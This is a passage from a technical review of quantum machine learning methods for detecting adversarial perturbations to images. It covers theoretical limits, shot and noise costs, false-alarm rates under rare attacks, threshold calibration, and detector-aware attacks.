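Banchi, Pereira and Pirandola (2021), in *Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning*, describe this kind of problem with averaged states. Here, ρ_clean is the state of an encoded clean image chosen at random, when we don't know which image was chosen, and ρ_adv is the equivalent state for perturbed images. The trace distance between ρ_clean and ρ_adv is at most the average trace distance between each encoded image and its perturbed version, and it can be much smaller.

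Suppose a single qubit encodes an input x as cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, clean inputs are 0 or π with equal probability, and an attacker adds 0.1 to either. The trace distance between each clean state and its perturbed version is about 0.05. But the two clean states average to the maximally mixed state, and so do the two perturbed ones, so no measurement on one copy can distinguish clean inputs from perturbed ones better than chance.

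More copies of the input make a perturbation easier to detect, because repeated measurements of a clean input always give the same result, while a perturbed input gives a different result about once in 400 runs. An ordinary program would need to check the number x only once to determine that it is neither 0 nor π.

### What encoding cannot add

The qubit example illustrates a general rule called the data-processing inequality: no processing step can make two sources of data easier to tell apart. For ordinary data, the counterpart of trace distance is

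Δ = ½ Σₓ |P(x | clean) − P(x | adversarial)|

and the best possible detector with equal odds is right with probability ½(1 + Δ). Banchi and colleagues show that the trace distance between the encoded averages never exceeds Δ. The proof imagines a device that outputs the quantum state together with an exact record of the pixels. With the record included, the trace distance is exactly Δ, since the state adds nothing to the record. Throwing the record away leaves only the encoded state, and discarding part of a system can never increase trace distance.

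The same argument applies to any number of copies. With more copies, the limit on the quantum detector's success can approach the classical limit but never exceed it. Encoding an image in qubits therefore cannot make a perturbation detectable if it is undetectable from the pixels.

For images, Δ is probably close to 1, because the fine patterns that attacks produce rarely occur in clean pictures. The pixels then contain nearly all the information a perfect detector would need, and the hard part is finding a rule that uses it. A quantum circuit could still help by producing a useful score with less computation, or by producing one that suits the problem better than existing scores. If the circuit is small enough to simulate, an ordinary computer can compute that better score too.

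Kwon, Lee and Bae (2023), in *Feature Map for Quantum Data in Classification*, apply the same rule to later stages of a circuit. Once the data are in a quantum state, no further gates or extra qubits can make two states more distinguishable. Classical machine learning, by contrast, can move classes further apart with each successive transformation.

Kwon and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their circuit measures an extra qubit and keeps the run only if the result is 0. The states that remain can be further apart than the originals, and they were in tests on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10. But the discarded runs also take loading time, and there is no gain across all the runs.

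Amplitude encoding may also lose much of the available difference. *Limitations of Amplitude Encoding on Quantum Classification* (2025) proves that, under broad assumptions about the data, the average of the encoded states tends towards one particular state as the amount of data grows. No optimisation method can then reduce the training loss below a certain floor. The result concerns ordinary classes, but clean and adversarial classes would probably be even more alike, since every adversarial example starts as a clean image.

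### Inputs that are quantum from the start

The argument changes if the input is itself a quantum state, such as light arriving at a sensor or the output of another quantum computer. The detector then has no list of pixels to go back to, so a badly chosen measurement permanently destroys information.

Barnett and Croke consider a single photon with either horizontal or left-circular polarisation. The fidelity of these states is ½, so the best measurement identifies the polarisation correctly 85 percent of the time. A device that sorts photons into horizontal and vertical would mistake a left-circular photon for a horizontal one half the time. Its success rate is therefore 75 percent, and no later computation can raise it to 85 percent.

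A joint measurement on several copies of a state can reveal more than measuring each copy separately. Banchi and colleagues point out that the usual practice of taking repeated shots is only a special case of joint measurement and may not be the best one. Storing the states as ordinary data is rarely practical, because a general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ − 1 complex numbers to describe, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Quantum Machine Learning* (2023). For 50 qubits, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers.

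A quantum detector could therefore have an advantage in checking quantum data for tampering. The detectors described so far mostly check digital images, network traffic and payment records, where this advantage does not exist.

### Perturbations large enough to change a label

A quantum classifier is also a measurement, so the same limits restrict how easily a perturbation can change its answer. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, turn this into a guarantee. If a classifier gives the clean state its label with probability p_A, which must be above ½, then it gives the same label to every state whose fidelity with the clean one satisfies

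F > ½ + √(p_A (1 − p_A))

The proof treats the classifier as a test for tampering that answers "clean" whenever it returns the original label. On the clean state, this test is wrong with probability 1 − p_A. The best test with that error rate mistakes the perturbed state for the clean one with probability β, so the classifier returns the original label on the perturbed state with at least that probability. If β is above ½, the classifier's answer does not change. For two classes the ½ threshold is exact, because when β is below it, the perturbation fools some classifier with the same p_A.

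When p_A = 0.9, an attack can change the label only if it lowers the fidelity to 0.8 or less. An observer who knew both states could detect a change that large from one copy at least 72 percent of the time. The digit perturbed at a strength of 0.1 has a fidelity of 0.915, so its label cannot change if the quantum classifier gave that label a probability above 0.78 on the clean image.

This is encouraging for detectors that protect a confident quantum classifier, but many quantum classifiers are not confident. Weber and colleagues also prove a simpler guarantee, that the label stays the same if the trace distance is less than half the gap between the two highest class probabilities. In the QAE++ experiments, the average gap on clean MNIST digits was 0.1977 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.099 in probability. A gap of that size guarantees the label of the example digit only up to an ε of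 about 0.016.

No such link exists for a classical network, which works on the pixels directly. A perturbation can change the label a classical network assigns while hardly affecting the encoded quantum state. This case is harder for a quantum detector, and the disagreement rule is meant to handle it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the fidelity guarantee on hardware in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*. They used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip to classify handwritten letters (Q or T) and 20-qubit quantum states. For ten inputs from each task, they strengthened an attack until the label changed, then compared the loss of fidelity at that point with the smallest loss theory allows. The average difference was only about 0.003.

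That agreement is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues measured the fidelity of only one of the 20 qubits, the output qubit. Ignoring the others cannot lower the fidelity, so the full states may have differed considerably more. The experiment therefore supports the guarantee for the output qubit, but it does not show that the attacks made nearly the smallest possible change to the input.

### How many shots a score needs

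The Helstrom bound assumes the best possible measurement. Practical detectors use simpler ones, such as the SWAP test. Its estimate of F from N shots has a standard error of

√((1 − F²) / N)

The average encoding fidelity of clean MNIST digits in QAE++ was about 0.975. Estimating a fidelity of 0.975 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 2,000 shots. Measuring the trash qubits directly takes about half as many, because it gives a standard error of √(F(1 − F)/N), where F is the fidelity and N is the number of shots.

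Miranskyy (2025), in *The Cost of Certainty*, finds the same factor of two in a related problem, checking whether a quantum program produces the state it should. With the inversion test, about 4,600 shots are enough for at least a 99 percent chance of detecting a state with a fidelity of 0.999. At a fidelity of 0.99, about 460 are enough.

A detector usually needs more shots than these figures suggest. When a program tester compares a correct state with itself, the inversion test on a perfect device always gives zeros, so a single nonzero result proves that the states differ. A clean digit with a fidelity of 0.975, however, gives a nonzero result in one run out of 40. An attack of size 0.01 would typically lower that fidelity by only about 0.001, even if the whole perturbation lay outside the subspace that the autoencoder preserves. The drop could reach about 0.01 only if the perturbation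 closely matched the part of the image already outside that subspace. To measure a drop of 0.001 with a standard error a quarter of that size, the SWAP test would need about 800,000 shots per image.

Taking more shots reduces the measurement error but not the variation in true fidelity among clean images.

Amplitude estimation could reduce the number of times the loading circuit has to be used. According to *Query-Optimal and Sample-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Estimating Fidelity to a Pure State* (2025), estimating a probability to within an error δ takes a number of uses proportional to 1/δ with this technique, compared with 1/δ² for ordinary repetition. But amplitude estimation links many of these uses into one long computation, so it requires a machine with very low error rates.

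### Loading, gate errors and drift

Every shot starts by loading the image again. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) says this step is often the biggest bottleneck in the running time of quantum machine learning, and West and colleagues estimate that amplitude-encoding one of their images takes a few thousand gates. At 3,000 gates per load, 2,000 shots would use six million gates to load one image. An ordinary computer also has to read all the pixels beforehand to work out which gates to apply, and by then it could have run a simple classical detector on them.

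The SWAP test adds gates of its own. *Scalable Quantum Algorithms for Noisy Quantum Computers* (2024) explains that most machines have to build each controlled swap from simpler gates, and this typically takes many of them. A shorter version does part of the computation on an ordinary computer, but it still needs gates between the two sets of qubits, which many chips cannot connect directly.

Typical error rates range from one in 100 to one in 10,000, according to the 2026 survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues. If each of 5,000 gates fails independently at these rates, the chance of a run without errors is:

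| Error rate per gate | Chance of no error in 5,000 gates |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% |

Error mitigation can correct the average result by combining many noisy runs. *Practical Quantum Error Mitigation for Near-Future Applications* (2017) gives the factor by which the number of runs must increase as (1 + 2e)^(2G), where e is the error rate and G is the number of gates. For 5,000 gates, this factor is about 7 at an error rate of one in 10,000, but nearly 500 million at one in 1,000, so mitigation could not correct the results of a circuit this size on most current hardware.

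Error rates also drift as a machine warms up, ages or goes out of calibration. Suppose errors multiply every fidelity by 0.80 when the threshold is set, and by 0.78 a few hours later. A clean image that scored 0.78 then scores 0.76. An attack at a strength of 0.05 causes a drop of about the same size, so drift alone could make a detector start flagging clean images. Running known clean images at regular intervals would reveal the change, but would require more shots. Miranskyy likewise warns that calibrating against a noisy baseline can push the number of shots beyond the theoretical estimates.

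### Noise as protection

Some researchers have argued that noise is useful. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, studied depolarising noise, which replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p. For a classifier with K classes, this changes the probability y_k of class k to

ỹ_k = p/K + (1 − p) y_k

The noise scrambles the effect of a perturbation along with everything else. Du and colleagues describe this using differential privacy, a guarantee that a small change to the input changes the output probabilities only slightly. They use this guarantee to derive a trace distance within which no attack can change the label, and they show that more noise strengthens the privacy guarantee. The result depends on no details of the classifier other than the noise level and the number of measurement outcomes, which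 they present as an advantage over classical methods that add noise.

A simulated test used a small classifier to separate two species of iris. With p = 0.5, the theory guaranteed that one test flower's label would not change under perturbations up to a trace distance of 0.02. An attack of that size failed to change the label, but one ten times as large succeeded.

The protection is weaker than it seems because the noise formula shrinks all the differences between class probabilities by the same factor, so the highest probability stays the highest. Du and colleagues prove this, and it holds for perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Although the noise changes what can be proved about the classifier from the privacy argument, the same adversarial examples fool it with or without the noise, given enough shots to read the probabilities accurately.

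For two classes, a short calculation shows that the distance the privacy argument guarantees is at most half the gap between the noiseless class probabilities. It approaches that value only when the output is almost pure noise. Weber and colleagues' simpler guarantee gives half the gap without any noise.

Du and colleagues show that the noise also increases the number of shots needed to read the label. The number grows as 1/(1 − p)², so it is four times as high at p = 0.5 as without noise, and 10,000 times as high at p = 0.99. In their finite-shot test, the classifier mislabeled the attacked flower with 50 shots but labeled it correctly with 500 and 5,000.

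*Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (Winderl, Franco and Lorenz, 2023) tested the idea in simulations on several datasets, including MNIST. Depolarising noise did not make classifiers with more than two classes more robust. The formula predicts this, since the simulations used exact probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless credit noise with making their 20-qubit classifiers more robust than comparable classical networks. On the letter images, the quantum classifier's robustness score was more than 64 times as high. The score rises as the output reacts less to an attack, reaching 0.5 when it does not react. The quantum classifier scored only 0.0089 before adversarial training, so the ratio compares two very small numbers. Noise of this kind also reduces the classifier's confidence on clean images, so a weaker reaction does not necessarily mean that changing the label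 takes a stronger attack.

Depolarising noise only harms a detector. It multiplies the difference between clean and perturbed scores by 1 − p, and by the data-processing inequality, no later step can restore the information a single copy has lost. The noise simulations on kernel detectors also showed no clear benefit.

Other kinds of noise can do more than blur the output. West and colleagues simulated their 200-layer classifier with several types of noise. Depolarising noise left its accuracy unchanged, and bit flips at a rate of 0.5 percent lowered it slightly. Amplitude damping, in which qubits lose energy and fall back towards 0, severely reduced accuracy. Damping pushes the results in one direction, so it can change which class has the highest reading.

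### The hardware forecast and the machines of 2026

In 2022, West and colleagues estimated that their 200-layer classifier would need between 1,000 and 10,000 gates, including data loading. They expected this to require error correction, which uses many physical qubits to make each reliable logical qubit. They roughly estimated that the classifier would need at least 5,000 physical qubits with error rates below about 0.5 percent. They expected 4,000-qubit devices to become available in 2025 and thought these might be enough.

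The estimate is probably too low for the detector. The detection test used the 500-layer classifier, and at 39 gates per layer its trainable part alone has 19,500 gates.

By late 2026, experiments on detection and robustness had not come close to this scale. Zhang and colleagues used 20 qubits without error correction, and the malware study from October 2026 ran its kernels on a 20-qubit processor, using six numbers per input. Miranskyy wrote in October 2025 that the field was still approaching the move from noisy machines to early error-corrected ones. The quantum computing company Quantinuum expects to deliver its first fully error-corrected computer in 2029, with error rates between one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion.

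Even at the worst of those error rates, a circuit of 25,000 gates would finish without an error about 78 percent of the time. The 500-layer classifier needs only ten logical qubits, so a machine with such error rates could probably run it. The classifier's results should then match the 2022 simulation.

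## False alarms and the choice of threshold

An error-free quantum computer would reproduce the simulation's false alarms too. When West and colleagues paired ConvNet with QVC500, the disagreement rule flagged 22.7 percent of clean images and 73.6 percent of attacked ones. Their test contained equal numbers of each, so about three in four flags were correct. Nobody knows how common adversarial examples are in practice, but they surely make up far less than half of inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, then in a million inputs the detector would catch 736 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 226,800 false alarms, so only about 0.3 percent of its flags would be correct.

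### The effect of rare attacks

Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial. With FPR and TPR for the false-positive and true-positive rates, Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are right:

P(attack | flag) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Half of the detector's flags are correct when FPR = π · TPR / (1 − π). With one attack per 1,000 inputs and a true-positive rate of 73.6 percent, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.07 percent, roughly 300 times lower than the measured rate. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because at the measured false-positive rate only 0.44 percent of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every attack.

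| Attacks among the inputs | Flags that are right | FPR at which half the flags would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 76% | 74% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.2% | 0.74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.074% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.007% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. The example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent are right, and Axelsson expects that nobody will then care about the alarms. According to *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*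 (2022), the developers of a detector for malicious commands got far more false alarms than they expected and only later worked out that the rarity of attacks was the reason.

### Setting a threshold from clean images

Unlike the disagreement rule, a detector with a numerical score, such as a quantum autoencoder's encoding fidelity, lets the operator aim for a particular false-positive rate:

1. Set aside n clean inputs that played no part in training the detector.
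2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest (most suspicious) to highest.
3. Flag any new input that scores below the k-th lowest of them.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the n calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The detector flags it in k of those positions, so the expected false-positive rate is k/(n + 1), or less if some scores are tied. The rule requires no adversarial examples.

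With the 2,000 validation images of QAE++, k = 20 would give an expected false-positive rate of 1 percent. Choosing k = 1 would give 0.05 percent, the lowest rate above zero that 2,000 images allow. That is just low enough for the example with one attack per 1,000 inputs. The rule doesn't determine how many attacks the detector would still catch at that threshold.

The expected rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, and most users have only one. Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across sets. With n = 2,000 and k = 20, about one set in 20 gives a false-positive rate above 1.4 percent. With k = 1, about one set in seven gives a rate above 0.1 percent, twice the intended value. A cautious user can choose a lower k, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Setting the threshold at the 13th lowest of the 2,000 scores,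 for example, gives at least a 95 percent chance that the actual rate is at most 1 percent.

The calibration images must also be clean. Any attacks hidden among them will tend to have the lowest scores and pull the threshold down. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually lowers the false-positive rate below its target and makes the detector miss more true outliers. With k = 20, ten hidden attacks could halve the false-positive rate and make similar attacks more likely to go undetected.

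An operator may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the false-positive rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, can limit this share, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a textbook treatment. Each of m new inputs gets a p-value of (1 + k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is the number of those at or below the input's own score. The procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i·q/m, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the flags is wrong, and the operator doesn't need to know in advance how common attacks are.

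This method needs a lot of calibration data when attacks are rare. With 2,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. For a batch of 10,000 inputs and q = ½, the procedure then flags either nothing or at least ten inputs, so a lone attack would usually be missed.

### How many clean images a claim requires

A detector with a false-positive rate of p raises no alarms on n clean inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so if a detector raises no alarms on n clean inputs, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number of clean inputs a detector must pass without an alarm as 299 for a limit of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent, and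 29,956 for 0.01 percent.

If the detector does raise some alarms, the limit is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5 percent of the time. This is about 4.7/n for one alarm, 6.3/n for two and 17/n for ten. For the two main image studies, the limits are:

| Detector and images | Alarms on clean images | Observed FPR | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet and QVC500, FMNIST | 227 of 1,000 | 22.7% | 25% |
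| QAE++, MNIST | 0 of 8,000 | 0% | 0.04% |
| QAE++, FMNIST | 10 of 8,000 | 0.13% | 0.21% |

The test on a thousand clean images showed that the disagreement rule raises too many false alarms, but a test of that size could not show that a better detector's false-alarm rate was low enough. Even if the detector flagged none of the images, the upper limit on that rate would be 0.3 percent, four times the rate at which half its flags would be correct.

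QAE++ on MNIST does meet that target. With one attack per 1,000 inputs and the false-positive rate at its upper limit, 70 percent of its flags would be correct against FGSM at a strength of 0.30, 51 percent at 0.20, and only 4 percent at 0.10. At 0.05, it flagged two attacked images and no clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On FMNIST, it flagged more clean images and fewer attacked ones. At the observed false-positive rate, only about 20 percent of its flags there would be correct, even at a strength of 0.30.

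These limits hold only if the detector was fixed before the test. Andrews and colleagues chose the two tolerances in their threshold to balance rejecting wrong labels against rejecting right ones, but they don't say which images they used to judge that balance. If they used the test images, the true limits could be somewhat higher.

### Error rates in quantum intrusion detection

Research on quantum intrusion detection is older and larger than research on quantum detection of adversarial perturbations, and it raises the same statistical questions. Intrusion detectors separate malicious network traffic from normal traffic. The malicious traffic is not made up of small changes optimised to fool another model, so these studies do not test adversarial-example detectors. They do show how carefully researchers in a related field measure false alarms.

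Fernández-Barrios and colleagues included 21 of the 25 articles that an earlier survey had selected, partly for quality. Only five of the 21 contained usable operating points, meaning results from which they could work out a false-positive rate and at least a range for the true-positive rate at the same setting. They could not obtain the full methods and results of six of the 21, which may contain some of the missing figures.

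The five articles supplied 24 operating points, but most are weak evidence. Ten were reported as training results, four were percentages without counts, and four came from Payares and Martinez-Santos, who adjusted their detectors after looking at test results. The other six came from two articles, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues could not verify that the test data were independent in either. Only one of the six, from a detector by Kim and Madhavi that flagged 12 of 6,000 normal cases, has an upper limit on the false alarm rate below 1 percent.

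In the best result from Payares and Martinez-Santos, a quantum support vector machine flagged two of 442 normal cases and missed one of 443 attacks. The observed false-positive rate is 0.45 percent, but with so small a sample the upper limit is 1.4 percent. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, 18 percent of flags would be correct at the observed rate and 7 percent at the upper limit. Even that limit is hypothetical, because the calculation assumes that nobody adjusted the detector after testing.

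In another of the five articles, Elsedimy and colleagues compared a quantum support vector machine with a random forest, a standard classical method. The quantum model had a much lower false-positive rate (3.3 percent, compared with 6.9) and caught almost as many attacks (93.7 percent, compared with 94.0). But if one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise the share of flags that were correct only from 1.3 to 2.7 percent.

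Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also warn that related records are not independent observations. Thousands of packets from one session may contain little more information than a few. The same would apply to an image detector tested on consecutive frames from one camera.

### Unusual images and new cameras

Both image studies drew their clean test images from the same datasets as their training images. Neither measured false alarms on non-adversarial images that are blurred, badly lit or unusual.

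Results from classical detectors suggest that images no attacker has altered can still cause false alarms. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tested detectors that flag an image if a network reconstructs it badly, which is close to what a quantum autoencoder does. They flagged nearly all the digits in Corrupted MNIST, which are altered in ways that do not seem to affect human readers. The paper treats this as a success because ordinary classifiers often misread such digits, but someone looking for attackers would consider the flags false alarms.

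*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured the effect of random noise on another classical detector, using only images whose label the noise did not change. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent on clean images, noise of up to 0.03 per pixel left the rate practically unchanged, but noise of about 0.125 per pixel raised it to 12.4 percent.

Encoding fidelity is probably also sensitive to noise. If an autoencoder keeps k of ten qubits, about 1 − 2ᵏ/1,024 of the squared length of random noise lies outside the subspace it preserves. That is three quarters even when it keeps eight qubits. Noise from a grainy sensor could therefore lower the fidelity about as much as an attack of the same size. Amplitude encoding discards overall brightness, so a camera that dims every pixel by the same factor would not change the fidelity, but one that adds a faint grey haze could lower it.

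The earlier limits on the disagreement rule's false-positive rate still apply, but they are calculated from the two classifiers' error rates on the new images. If a new camera makes one classifier much less accurate than the other, false alarms are certain to increase.

Resetting the threshold can reduce false alarms when clean images come from a new source. *USAD* (2026) tested a classical detector on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. The scores of the two groups were almost perfectly separable, so a threshold set to flag only a few percent of the new clean data could still catch attacks. But the detector scores whole batches of images at once, which makes the task easier. Resetting the threshold also requires the operator to know that the source has changed and to collect clean images from it.

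### Drift after calibration

A quantum score can also change because the hardware noise changes, even when the images do not. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio (2025) show that the argument behind the k/(n + 1) rule breaks down if this noise changes over time, because a score measured today is no longer equally likely to take each rank among scores measured yesterday. Park and Simeone (2023) had stated in *Quantum Conformal Prediction for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Quantum Machine Learning* that such guarantees hold regardless of drift, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the proof assumes stable noise.

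They tested the problem on an IBM processor with 10,000 inputs and 100 shots for each. The task was to output a set of values that contains the true answer 90 percent of the time. With an ordinary threshold, the success rate wandered above and below 90 percent during the run. A simple correction kept it closer to the target. After each input, the method updates the error rate αᵢ that it uses to set the threshold:

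αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + γ(α − errᵢ)

Here α is the target error rate, errᵢ is 1 if the last answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a small step size. All the data came from a single day, and Spencer and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the wandering to drift. A detector could use a similar correction, but this would require knowing whether past inputs were clean, which operators often never find out. Known clean images could provide that feedback, but they would take extra shots.

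Other measurements differ on how severe drift is. *Claim against Measurement* (2026) describes running the same small circuit every half hour on a 54-qubit IQM machine. Over one weekend, the time of measurement accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the readings. Most averages were below 0.30, but they reached 0.346 during the second night. In a longer run, recalibration did not remove the drift. *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (2026) reports much steadier results from an IBM machine, with errors that varied by about 2.7 percent over six weeks.

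Drift that does not affect a physics result can still disrupt a detector that relies on small differences in fidelity. It also makes calibration less reliable, because scoring 2,000 images within an hour gives little information about how scores vary over a week. In *Detecting and tracking drift in quantum information processors*, Proctor, Revelle and colleagues (2019) described the effect of drift on applications as largely unknown. Its effect on adversarial-example detectors is still largely unknown, because both main image studies used simulations.

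### Alarms that attackers provoke

Some attackers may want the detector to raise alarms. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" adversary who keeps setting off intrusion alarms until administrators ignore or disable them, perhaps before a real attack. Axelsson mentions a similar practice among burglars, who prefer to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

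*RedHerring Attack* (2025) studies how an attacker can deliberately cause false alarms in detectors for text classifiers. The attacker changes a text so that it triggers the detector while the classifier still gives the right label. A human moderator who checks the flag sees nothing wrong, loses time and gradually stops trusting the detector.

Quantum detectors are probably vulnerable to the same strategy. Tscharke and colleagues' PGD attacks on a quantum kernel detector included normal inputs changed to look anomalous. The disagreement rule also flags any input that fools only the quantum classifier. Calibrating on clean images does not protect against this strategy, because the k/(n + 1) limit on false alarms applies only to unmanipulated inputs.

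### What a flag costs

If a person has to check every flag and each check takes one minute, the 227,500 or so flags from a million inputs would take about 3,800 hours. With a false-positive rate of 0.07 percent, the same inputs would produce about 1,500 flags and 25 hours of work. Only about one flag in 310 would be right in the first case, so checking would be worthwhile only if stopping an attack were worth at least 310 times the cost of a check.

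Refusing to answer is easier for the operator but leaves users to deal with false alarms. A website can ask someone to upload a picture again, but a self-driving car, one of the applications West and colleagues have in mind, cannot wait for a person or ignore its camera for long. At 30 frames per second, a false-positive rate of 22.7 percent means almost seven false alarms every second.

Responding to every alarm immediately may not be the best policy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

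Grouping inputs by sender could make even the disagreement rule useful. If flags were independent, 100 clean images from one sender would produce about 23 flags, give or take four, while 100 attacked images would produce about 74. The operator could investigate only senders with more than about 50 flags, a number an ordinary sender would almost never reach. But an honest sender with an unusual camera might also exceed it, and an attacker could spread the images over many accounts.

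## Attackers who know about the detector

A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary inputs does not depend on attackers, but its true-positive rate does. Most of the true-positive rates given so far come from attacks built to fool a classifier, with no attention to the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an input x′ that meets three conditions together:

1. No pixel of x′ differs from the original by more than ε.
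2. The classifier gives x′ a wrong label.
3. The score s(x′) falls on the clean side of the threshold τ.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector. A detector withstands adaptive attacks if capable attackers rarely find an adversarial input that it misses. Experiments cannot show that no such input exists, so how convincing a good result is depends on how strong the tested attacks were.

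Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker by what they know about the detector. The weakest does not know that it exists, and the strongest knows everything about it, including its parameters. An intermediate attacker knows how the detector works and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the attack transferring to the real detector.

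### Ten classical detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Against adaptive attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Each attack worked mainly by choosing a single function that is low only when the classifier mislabels the input and the detector does not flag it, then minimising that function by following its gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of function often made a detector look far stronger than it was. One failed adaptive attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that a detector is robust.

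One of the ten detectors was a neural network trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it caught 98 percent of new adversarial images made without accounting for it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5 percent.

Three of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, the classical counterpart of a quantum autoencoder with amplitude encoding. They applied it in different ways, some to the network rather than the image, so their failure suggests that quantum autoencoders may also fail but does not prove it. Carlini and Wagner also caution against testing on MNIST alone, because some detectors that made attacks slightly harder there had no visible effect on CIFAR-10. Tests of quantum image detectors have so far used mostly MNIST and FMNIST.

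### Why strong detection is hard to believe

Tramèr and colleagues did the same to later defences in 2020. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. An image counts as safe at distance ε for a classifier and its detector if they accept the clean image with the right label and either flag or correctly label every perturbed version within ε. Tramèr proves that any such pair can be turned into a classifier that never flags anything and still labels every safe image correctly under perturbations of up to ε/2.

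The new classifier works like this on an input x̂:

1. Run the pair on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it flags x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the pair accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose x̂ is a perturbed version of a safe image x, at most ε/2 away. The search must find an image that the pair accepts, because x is one and lies within the search radius of ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The pair never accepts a wrong label that close to a safe image, so the label is correct.

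For a neural network, the search in step 2 is too slow for the construction to be a practical classifier, but the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. According to Tramèr, there is growing evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power, and nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by using slower computation. A claim about a detector at ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

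Tramèr gives the example of a detector with 90 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255. It implies a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known result at the time was about 79 percent. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed this. Later re-evaluations broke many of these detectors completely. The theorem does not prove such results false, but it shows that they need strong evidence.

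The proof does not depend on how the detector computes its answer, and Tramèr notes that the result extends to randomised detectors, so it covers quantum ones. Under the definition of a safe image, every flag on a clean input is also a failure, so the pairing of ConvNet with QVC500 has a failure rate of at least 22.7 percent on FMNIST even without an attack.

### Fooling two classifiers at once

To beat the disagreement rule, an attacker must make both networks give the same wrong label. The transfer experiments by West and colleagues suggest that this is feasible, since attacks built on the quantum classifier also fooled the classical networks. With ten classes, the fooled networks could still give different wrong labels, which an attacker can try to prevent by targeting one particular label. West and colleagues built each attack on a single network, so they did not test a joint attack on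 both.

Comparing more quantum classifiers would probably not help much. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, trained eight of them on MNIST digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Two were quantum versions of convolutional networks, and six were layered circuits with depths from five to ten. An iterative gradient attack produced images of a 1 and a 9 that fooled all eight with high confidence. These images had about 96 percent fidelity to the originals, and a person can still read the digits easily.

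Gong and Deng also trained the circuits to recognise two magnetic phases of a chain of quantum spins. With perturbations of strength 0.18, they could alter 37 percent of the test states to fool three classifiers at once. An attacker who knew only one of the three could still do this, but for noticeably fewer states.

Their theorem gives a strength at which an attack on k classifiers is certain to succeed on at least a share R of inputs:

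ε² ≥ (4/2ⁿ) · ln( 2k / (μ(1 − R)) )

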